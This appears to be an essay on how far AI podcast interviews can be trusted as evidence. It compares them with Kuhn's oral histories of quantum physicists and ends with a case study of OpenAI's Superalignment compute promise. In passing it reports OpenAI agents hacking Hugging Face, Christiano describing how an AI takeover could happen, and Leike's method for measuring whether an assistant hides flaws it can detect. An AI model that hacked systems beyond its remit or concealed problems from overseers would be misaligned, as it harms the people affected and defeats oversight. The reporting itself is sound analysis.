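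None of this shows that a sponsor changed a question. Patel did not go easy on Huang, even though Nvidia is the main supplier of one of the podcast's sponsors. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the two argued, often heatedly, about selling AI chips to China. Huang, whose company makes the chips, wanted to sell them. Patel presented his opposition as playing devil's advocate, though he probably believed most of it, according to the commentary.

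Grok Bot is a more unusual case because it also helps to make the show. In the advertisement, Patel says it matches his notes to moments in the transcript, suggests edits and proposes short clips. Many people see only the clips, so one AI company's product now has some influence over which remarks by its competitors' staff they see. Patel reviews the suggestions himself, and there is no sign that the tool favours xAI, though a listener could not tell if it did.

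Investments are harder to spot than sponsors. In the description of a May 2026 episode of *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel disclosed that he is an angel investor in MatX, a chip start-up whose chief executive, Reiner Pope, was the guest. American Affairs was therefore too generous when it wrote that Patel is free of financial conflicts of interest because he has never worked for an AI lab, since he can have a financial interest without working for one. Pope also appeared that April, two weeks after Huang. MatX hopes to sell chips to the same customers as Nvidia, so if Patel had already invested when he interviewed Huang, he was questioning him while owning part of a small competitor. Pope's episodes are blackboard lessons on how chips work, which leaves little room for favouritism. The Limitless Podcast, from the company behind Bankless, discloses investments more systematically. Josh Kale's show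 notes for an interview with Patel about his book link to a page of investment disclosures.

Companies also run their own podcasts. Google DeepMind has one, and so does the chip designer Arm, whose chief executive, Rene Haas, interviewed Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Arm's introduction lists Huang's honorary degrees, his industry medals and the magazines that named him the world's best chief executive. Nvidia builds processors on Arm's designs, so Haas was interviewing a customer. A recording like this is good evidence of what both companies want to be known for, but it is unlikely to include questions that Huang would have preferred to avoid.

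### A sympathetic interview and a debate

A sympathetic interviewer gives the guest time to make a full argument. Mowshowitz wrote that the November 2026 episode with Christiano was, more than usual, an opportunity for the guest to explain his view and deliver an urgent message. Christiano used it to explain how an AI takeover could happen, why slowing down later would be hard, and what he thinks of the current plans for alignment. An opponent might have disputed his first point and kept him from finishing.

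A host who knows the subject can also get a guest to admit ignorance without being hostile. In September 2026, OpenAI's Brown told Patel about 10,000 AI agents that had worked together on a famous mathematical problem. Patel was surprised that splitting the work among so many agents hadn't wasted more effort. Brown answered that "we don't have very good science" on running agents together at this scale. A press release about the work would probably have left that admission out. But the system was unreleased, as Patel pointed out, so he could not test Brown's claims about it.

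Doom Debates works differently, and Shapira's second interview there with Noah Smith shows that pressing a guest can both draw out useful answers and spoil them. The interview's title, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, suggests a dramatic change of mind. Smith said he now put the risk of extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10%, mainly because people might use AI agents to make a deadly virus. When Shapira asked what he would have answered a year earlier, Smith said, "Probably about ten percent, I think." Shapira replied that he had thought they were announcing a big update.

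Smith and Shapira then spent several minutes clarifying the figures. Smith's earlier 0.1% was for extinction alone, and he guessed that he would have given about 1% for the collapse of civilization. He had been thinking mostly about a godlike superintelligence. He still thought that danger was small, but he was now considering a different one. Shapira eventually asked whether the new figure was roughly ten times higher, and Smith agreed, so the "10x" in the title is the host's wording. It fits the figures for collapse. Comparing the new 10% with the 0.1% Smith gave in December gives a factor of a hundred, but those two figures are for different outcomes.

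Smith also explained where the 10% came from. He had asked several AI models, which started at 1.5%, and "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached 10%. He had also looked at forecasts by AI insiders, which clustered around zero and around 10%. This explanation is useful to anyone thinking of citing the number, and a host who accepted the number without question might not have heard it.

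The pressure also caused problems. Smith told Shapira that he wasn't good at asking about conditional probabilities, and Shapira answered that they could cut and reorder things. Later, Smith said that he becomes *less* worried when AI agents go off track. Shapira guessed the wrong reason, and Smith asked him to "solicit my explanation instead of attempt to guess and check". Smith's reasons were that an AI that doesn't always obey is harder for a malicious person to use, and that small incidents give society a warning before a large one. If Smith had been more polite or more tired, he might not have corrected Shapira.

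Having two guests with opposing views doesn't guarantee a debate. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to argue but found that they agreed on a lot. When Patel opened by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo replied that he thought people would probably lose control without a substantial slowdown, not that everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. Erdil, listed in the table as the doubtful guest, put the chance of AI rapidly improving itself to superhuman levels within three years at 10–20%, which many people outside these shows would consider alarmingly high. When the sceptic is someone like Erdil, listeners learn a lot about a narrow disagreement and may mistake it for the full range of views.

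The host's opinion matters in every format, and it can change quickly. According to the August 2026 description of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel had historically been sceptical that AI could improve itself into a vast population of superintelligences soon after reaching human level. By late November, he was defending his own forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Readers may want to check whether he pressed Christiano in November on the points he had raised with Greenblatt in August.

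### Does trust produce better answers?

The argument for hosts like Patel is that guests tell them things they wouldn't tell a reporter. An essay in American Affairs gives two reasons. Patel has the technical background to follow his guests and ask about gaps in the theory. He also rarely brings up political controversies, even with founders who are constantly in the news, which the essay says helps build the trust that lets guests think out loud.

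At least one recent episode suggests that a host need not avoid awkward subjects to keep this trust. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) covers the outside investigation that Cotra helped write up, and about two weeks later Patel interviewed Brown, an OpenAI employee. The chapter on Hugging Face and alignment takes up 21 minutes of the Brown interview, about a quarter of the episode. Patel didn't avoid the subject, though the chapter heading alone doesn't show how hard his questions were.

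A broader version of this check would be fairly easy. Someone could list the lawsuits, accidents and resignations that newspapers reported about a guest's employer in the three months before each interview, and count how many the host raised. If trusted hosts raise far fewer than reporters do, they are probably keeping that trust by avoiding these subjects.

Researchers could test whether the answers are better by comparing the same guests in different settings. Huang is a convenient first case. In December 2025 he spoke at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) begins with him and the host learning that they both started their careers washing dishes in restaurants. Four months later he had his argument with Patel. Researchers could take twenty people like him who spoke to both a technical podcaster and a reporter within six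 months, and remove the names from the transcripts. Readers would then count the new and specific facts, the admissions that could embarrass the guest's employer, and the questions the guest dodged. The counts should be per thousand words, since a podcast guest may talk for two hours and a reporter's source for twenty minutes.

It would also help to separate the host's expertise from the guest's trust. The Huang interview had a knowledgeable host but little warmth, while the think-tank event was very warm. If heated interviews by expert hosts contain the most admissions, the host's knowledge matters more than the guest's comfort, and the usual defence of sympathetic interviews is only partly right.

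Even this comparison would be a little unfair to reporters, because much of what they learn about AI companies comes from documents and anonymous employees, and none of it would appear in a transcript of an interview with the chief executive.

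## Checking spoken testimony against other records

By the end of the 1950s, the physicists who had created quantum mechanics were dying, and hardly anyone had documented how they developed the theory. Einstein died in 1955, John von Neumann in 1957 and Wolfgang Pauli in 1958. A group of American physicists and historians set up Sources for History of Quantum Physics, a project to collect letters and manuscripts and to interview those still alive. Thomas Kuhn, a historian with a doctorate in physics, led it from 1962 to 1964. As Potters (2026) explains in *Why would you expect me to remember that?*, nobody had attempted oral history of science on this scale before, so Kuhn and his colleagues learned to interview mostly through practice.

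### What Kuhn hoped to hear

Before interviewing each physicist, Kuhn and his colleague John Heilbron compiled a biography and a bibliography, studied most of the physicist's published work, and wrote a long list of questions, which they handed over in advance. Heilbron later called the questions "ridiculously detailed". The team recorded about 200 interviews with about 100 people, including Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac. They microfilmed the transcripts with their preparatory notes and collected documents, so a reader can see what the interviewers knew beforehand.

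The physicists who sponsored the project wanted to learn where the ideas of quantum theory had come from. Kuhn wanted to know this too, but he didn't expect to learn it directly from the interviews. He knew that scientists tend to remember working towards whatever they eventually discovered, even when their papers show them looking for something else. He thought that comparing a faulty recollection with the papers would often give clues to how the work had gone. He was surprised by how many people remembered nothing at all.

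Kuhn described these hopes from memory in 1991, nearly thirty years later, and scholars disagree about his account. The historian Anke te Heesen argues that he wanted the interviews to support his theory of scientific revolutions, published in 1962. The same explanation appears in Physics Today's *Oppenheimer reflects on his early career* (2026). Potters, in *Sharpening Philosophical Concepts*, finds little evidence for it. The 1961 funding proposal mentions Kuhn's book as forthcoming but doesn't describe its contents, and the project's later reports don't refer to the book's ideas.

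Potters has the better case because it rests on papers from the time as well as on what Kuhn said later. The case isn't conclusive, since applicants don't put all their private hopes into a funding proposal, and Kuhn did ask several physicists about a "crisis" in their field, a central term in his book.

### What the physicists remembered

In the first year's report, Kuhn's team complained that many physicists had forgotten "almost all of the random groping for solutions". Branwen thinks papers leave out this same trial and error, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes interviews will restore it. Most of the physicists were in their seventies or eighties and were recalling events from more than forty years earlier.

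Bohr gave a wrong account of how he developed the model of the atom he published in 1913, which is worse than forgetting. The model explained the Balmer formula, a rule for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. From hints in Bohr's letters and the published paper, Kuhn or Heilbron guessed that he had worked out a detailed version before he saw that the formula was relevant. They asked him about it repeatedly, but Bohr called the questions "silly" and insisted that he could have done no significant work on such models without the formula. Documents that turned up later showed that he had done significant work without it.

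Nobody was better placed than Bohr to know, and he had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Kuhn and Heilbron called such memory errors typical. They thought physicists had trouble even imagining that they had once done work that was later discarded.

The interviewers caused some of the disappointment themselves. In 1914 James Franck and Gustav Hertz carried out experiments that people later regarded as the first confirmation of Bohr's model, although their paper doesn't mention Bohr. Franck told Kuhn that he hadn't heard of Bohr's paper when they wrote theirs, and that he read it in 1916 while paralysed in a military hospital. Kuhn kept asking when Franck had first heard of Bohr's idea. He didn't ask how a paper on atomic theory had reached a wounded soldier in wartime, or whether the war had affected Franck's research, which Potters regards as a missed opportunity.

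The physicists gave good accounts of their teachers, their institutes and what it had felt like to work in physics in the 1920s, which Kuhn's team found hard to learn from any other source. But by the second year the team reported that such stories lacked detail and increasingly repeated familiar material. It concluded that manuscripts and published records "will remain the first and the richest sources". Kuhn later used the collection heavily, including for a paper with Heilbron on Bohr's atom.

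### Oppenheimer on tape and on paper

Kuhn interviewed Robert Oppenheimer in November 1963. The AIP archive's page for the interview, *Robert Oppenheimer on his early years and quantum physics*, warns that the transcript "diverges from the recording in certain places" because its makers intended it to be read on its own. The page doesn't list these places, so readers have to compare the transcript with the recording to find them.

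For decades, only scholars and their students had access to the collection, and anyone who wanted this interview also had to write to Oppenheimer's son. Biographers relied on the transcript, most prominently in the book that the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* was based on. The transcript and the audio became public in April 2026.

Listeners can now hear Oppenheimer pause for several seconds at a time, which the typescript doesn't show. But according to Physics Today, the first tape is so distorted at the start of each side that the words are barely intelligible for about 13½ minutes. For those passages, the transcript is still the only practical source, despite its divergences from the recording.

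In 1960 the journalist Robert Cahn asked Oppenheimer about the line "I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds", which Oppenheimer said had come to mind when he saw the first nuclear explosion. His answer seems to be the longest surviving version of the story in his own words. The audio appears to be lost, so anyone who quotes the answer is relying on a typist who didn't know the Hindu story behind the line. The typist shortened Cahn's questions, misspelled the hero Arjuna as "Argina", and described a god's four-armed form as "fore-armed".

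### Memory and performance

Podcast guests mostly describe what they think now or did recently, so memory matters less than it did for the physicists Kuhn interviewed, who were recalling events from forty or more years earlier. Memory still matters when a guest recounts how something began, as Rein did with METR's first chart, though that chart was only nine months old when he described it.

Public performance matters more in podcasts than in Kuhn's interviews. Kuhn's recordings went to a few libraries, where scholars would consult them years later. A podcast guest may be speaking to an employer, investors, rivals and possible recruits, all of whom can listen within weeks. Even Oppenheimer was performing a little, because he knew his interview would help to shape his place in history. He barely mentioned how unhappy he had been as a student at Cambridge, and he left out the classmates at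 Göttingen who threatened to boycott a course unless the professor, Max Born, stopped him from interrupting.

Documents from the time are the best way to correct errors of memory. They are less useful for telling when a speaker is performing for an audience, since a company's announcement may be part of the same performance as its employee's interview. A better check for that is what the person told a different audience or said after leaving the job.

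Podcasts also have an advantage over Kuhn's interviews. A historian in 2060 who wants to know what alignment researchers believed in 2023 will have recordings from that year and won't have to ask them in old age. For that historian, an AXRP episode will be closer to one of Bohr's letters than to the interview Bohr gave late in life.

### How archives and podcasts keep interviews

Oral historians usually get the speaker's written consent, which can include limits on who may use the recording and when. These limits can encourage frankness, but they also exclude people who might have caught an error. The restrictions on Oppenheimer's interview lasted almost sixty years after his death. Podcast guests agree to immediate publication, so anyone can check what they said the same day, but they can't hold back the awkward parts for later release.

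Many oral historians let speakers correct their transcripts, much as 80,000 Hours let its guests review theirs. If an archive keeps the unedited tape, later readers can see what the speaker changed. But when a podcast lets a guest remove a remark, it normally cuts the remark from the released audio too, and nobody outside the show can tell. In 1966 a documentary crew filmed Oppenheimer talking about the physicist Enrico Fermi for 36 minutes and used very little of it, but the raw footage went to an archive and is now online. Podcasters don't customarily archive their raw recordings, even for heavily cut episodes.

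Archives also keep different versions of an interview separate. For the Oppenheimer interview, AIP offers the original typescript, a formatted transcript and the audio. A podcast transcript is usually one web page that its owner can change at any time. For example, AXRP's transcript of its interview with Jan Leike contains the word "hypothesissingu", probably because someone began typing "singular learning theory", which comes up a moment later, in the wrong place. Filan could delete the extra letters, or make a more important change, without leaving any record of it on the page.

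Audio can also change without notice. A podcast feed is a list of links to sound files, and a publisher can replace a file, cut a passage from it or stop paying to store it. Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment episodes have disappeared or changed. Archived recordings deteriorate too, as the first Oppenheimer tape shows, but Kuhn's team protected the transcripts by sending microfilm copies to libraries in the United States and Europe. Reposting transcripts on forums, as Filan does, gives the text some of the same protection but doesn't preserve the sound, so a writer who relies on an episode should save a copy of the audio.

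### A checking procedure

The following steps adapt these lessons to podcasts.

1. Find the recording and note the time at which the remark begins. Take the wording from the audio, since even a careful archive's transcript may differ from it.
2. Restore the question. In 1963, Kuhn told the American physicist Edwin Kemble that he had the impression American physicists felt little "acute crisis" in the 1920s. Kemble answered that almost nobody there could have picked up "a crisis of that kind". Anyone who quotes only the answer will credit Kemble with Kuhn's word.
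3. Fix the date of the recording. If the show doesn't give one, it lies between the latest event that the speakers mention and the release.
4. Look for later revisions in the speaker's posts, papers and other interviews, especially any that date from after a change of job.
5. Seek documents. The best ones date from the time and come from somebody with access other than the speaker. A firm denial is no reason to stop looking, as Bohr showed.
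6. State whether the quotation supports a claim about the speaker's view, an argument or a fact about the world.

The amount of work depends on the last step, so it helps to have a rough answer to that step at the start. The first three steps are usually enough to show that someone held a view in a given month, but the fourth is needed to say that the person still holds it. To cite an argument, a writer needs only the question and the full answer. For a fact about a company, most of the work is in the fifth step, and the documents may not be public.

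### Leike's plan for Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the team 20% of the computing power, or "compute", that it had already secured. Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team with Ilya Sutskever. On 27 July, Filan published *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a conversation of more than two hours with Leike about the plan.

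OpenAI's plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then have many copies of it work out how to align something much smarter. Filan pointed out that such a system would have to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong, which already sounded dangerous. He asked what would be left to solve if OpenAI could make that system safe.

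Leike answered that the AI wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper. Filan pointed out that this fitted badly with the aim of automating 99.9% of the research, since deciding what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the work. "That's right," Leike said, and explained that people would combine many small tasks into larger ones. He didn't show that enough of the hard thinking can be divided this way.

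He was more specific about how to tell whether an AI assistant is hiding something. Researchers take a good answer, such as a piece of computer code, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train a model to tell the two apart, which shows how often it can detect the flaw. They then ask the model to criticise the flawed version and count how often it mentions the problem:

$$\text{gap} = \text{share of flaws it can detect} - \text{share of flaws it mentions}$$

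If the assistant can detect 90% of the flaws but mentions only 60% (both figures are invented), the gap of 30 percentage points represents flaws it could have reported but didn't. Filan worried that the training might teach a model to spot things that merely *seem* like problems to people. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and hoped to measure the problem by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the method caught it.

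A reader can judge this exchange from the transcript without trusting Leike or knowing what later happened to his team. Those later events are relevant to the plan only because it needed a lot of compute. Leike said that one of the plan's main bets was to turn compute into alignment.

### The 85%

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave a probability that is easy to misquote. The chapter list places it shortly after 1:48:29. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the effort a 15% chance and asked why Leike was so optimistic. Leike replied that the market was about succeeding within four years, which could be much harder. He put the chance that "some version of the plan that we currently have" would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% the year before.

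Someone who quotes Leike's 85% without the question will probably attach it to the four-year goal, because that was the best-known part of the announcement. The market's 15% and his 85% concern different events, though they look like opposite answers to one question. His figure has no deadline, and "some version" could cover many outcomes, so the end of the team didn't prove him wrong. The four-year goal hasn't expired either, since it runs until mid-2027. Leike told Filan that if the team missed it, they would have to tell the public, but that team no longer exists.

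### What OpenAI promised

In his first answer, Leike said that OpenAI was committing the 20% "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He had just been talking about the new team, and his correction mid-sentence widened the promise from that team to work on the problem in general. The written announcement is just as broad. In it, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many other teams to contribute.

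Filan later asked why the figure was 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike answered (1:26:10 to 1:29:17) that OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show it was serious, but not so large that people would doubt it could still build leading models. He then defined "compute secured to date", which the announcement had left undefined, as everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had already ordered.

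This definition is the most useful part of the interview for anyone studying the promise. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in use and another 150 on order. By Leike's definition the promise was 50 units, though a reader of the announcement might think it was 20. The interview also shows that the promise didn't extend to computing power acquired later. Filan asked whether the proportion would stay the same as OpenAI acquired more, and Leike said it depended on how things went. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fixed 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

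Other parts of the interview add less. Leike told Filan that 20% was "not a small number at all", but he had already tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also discussed the plan in a 2023 interview with Wiblin. That interview may include different wording or further detail, but it isn't independent confirmation because Leike is the source for both.

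Even OpenAI's announcement is hardly independent of the interview, because its listed authors are Leike and Sutskever. If the two agree, Leike described the promise consistently, but a researcher needs other sources to check whether OpenAI kept it. Leike also had a reason to make the promise sound generous, since he ended the interview by inviting listeners to apply for jobs on the team.

### What happened to the compute

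Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, according to about six anonymous people familiar with its work. They also said that managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

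Kahn sometimes describes the promise as one to the team, which is narrower than what OpenAI wrote. But the article explains why it's hard to say whether OpenAI broke the promise. One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave several possible readings. The table shows the result of each reading as a percentage of the July 2023 compute for one year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
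|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The team lasted about ten months, so only the first column applies to it. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI failed under the first reading. Under the last reading, a team with 1% would have been exactly on schedule. We can't judge the second reading because the article doesn't give the amount the team received. OpenAI could also argue that other teams are still using compute on the problem. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm.

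Under the generous readings, the promise as worded might have been kept, but it wasn't kept as Leike understood it. He told Filan that the commitment assured the team of compute for its strategy, and he was "pretty optimistic" that it could get more if it had a good use for it. After resigning, he posted that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". The fourth step is meant to find this kind of revision, since Leike contradicted his earlier expectation when he no longer had a team to recruit for.

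Reporters disagreed on some details of that week. Kahn reports that Leike announced his resignation on the Friday. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* dates the resignation to earlier in the week and the criticism to the Friday, which would mean he had some time to think before posting it. CBS also reports him as saying that "product safety" had taken a back seat to shiny products. Leike had written "safety culture and processes", which covers how the company works as well as what it sells, so his own posts are the source to quote.

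Five of Kahn's sources said that the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but one said that the team had lacked compute from the beginning. If the five are right, Leike was probably describing his honest expectations in the AXRP interview in July, and circumstances changed afterward. If the team was short of compute from the start, he may already have had reason to doubt those expectations when he spoke to Filan. Leike's phrase "the past few months" fits the majority's account, but his posts came out four days before Kahn's article, so the sources could have read them before speaking to Kahn.

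Kahn reports that people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork. Still, other former employees' public silence before then is no sign that they thought the company had kept its promise.

OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets are the documents most likely to settle the question, because they would show how much each team received. Somebody would still have to decide which teams' work counted as aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI and its critics would probably disagree about that too. What Leike said in the interview about the team's size is easier to check. He said it had about 20 people and might reach 30 by the end of 2023, and Kahn counted about 25 when it closed.

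The interview is evidence of what Leike understood the promise to be, but not that OpenAI devoted 20% of its compute to alignment. A writer could write: "In an interview released on 27 July 2023 (AXRP episode 24, after 1:26:10), Jan Leike, then co-lead of the team, said that the 20% covered compute on order as well as in use. In May 2024, Kahn reported in Fortune, citing anonymous sources, that the team never received close to that share."
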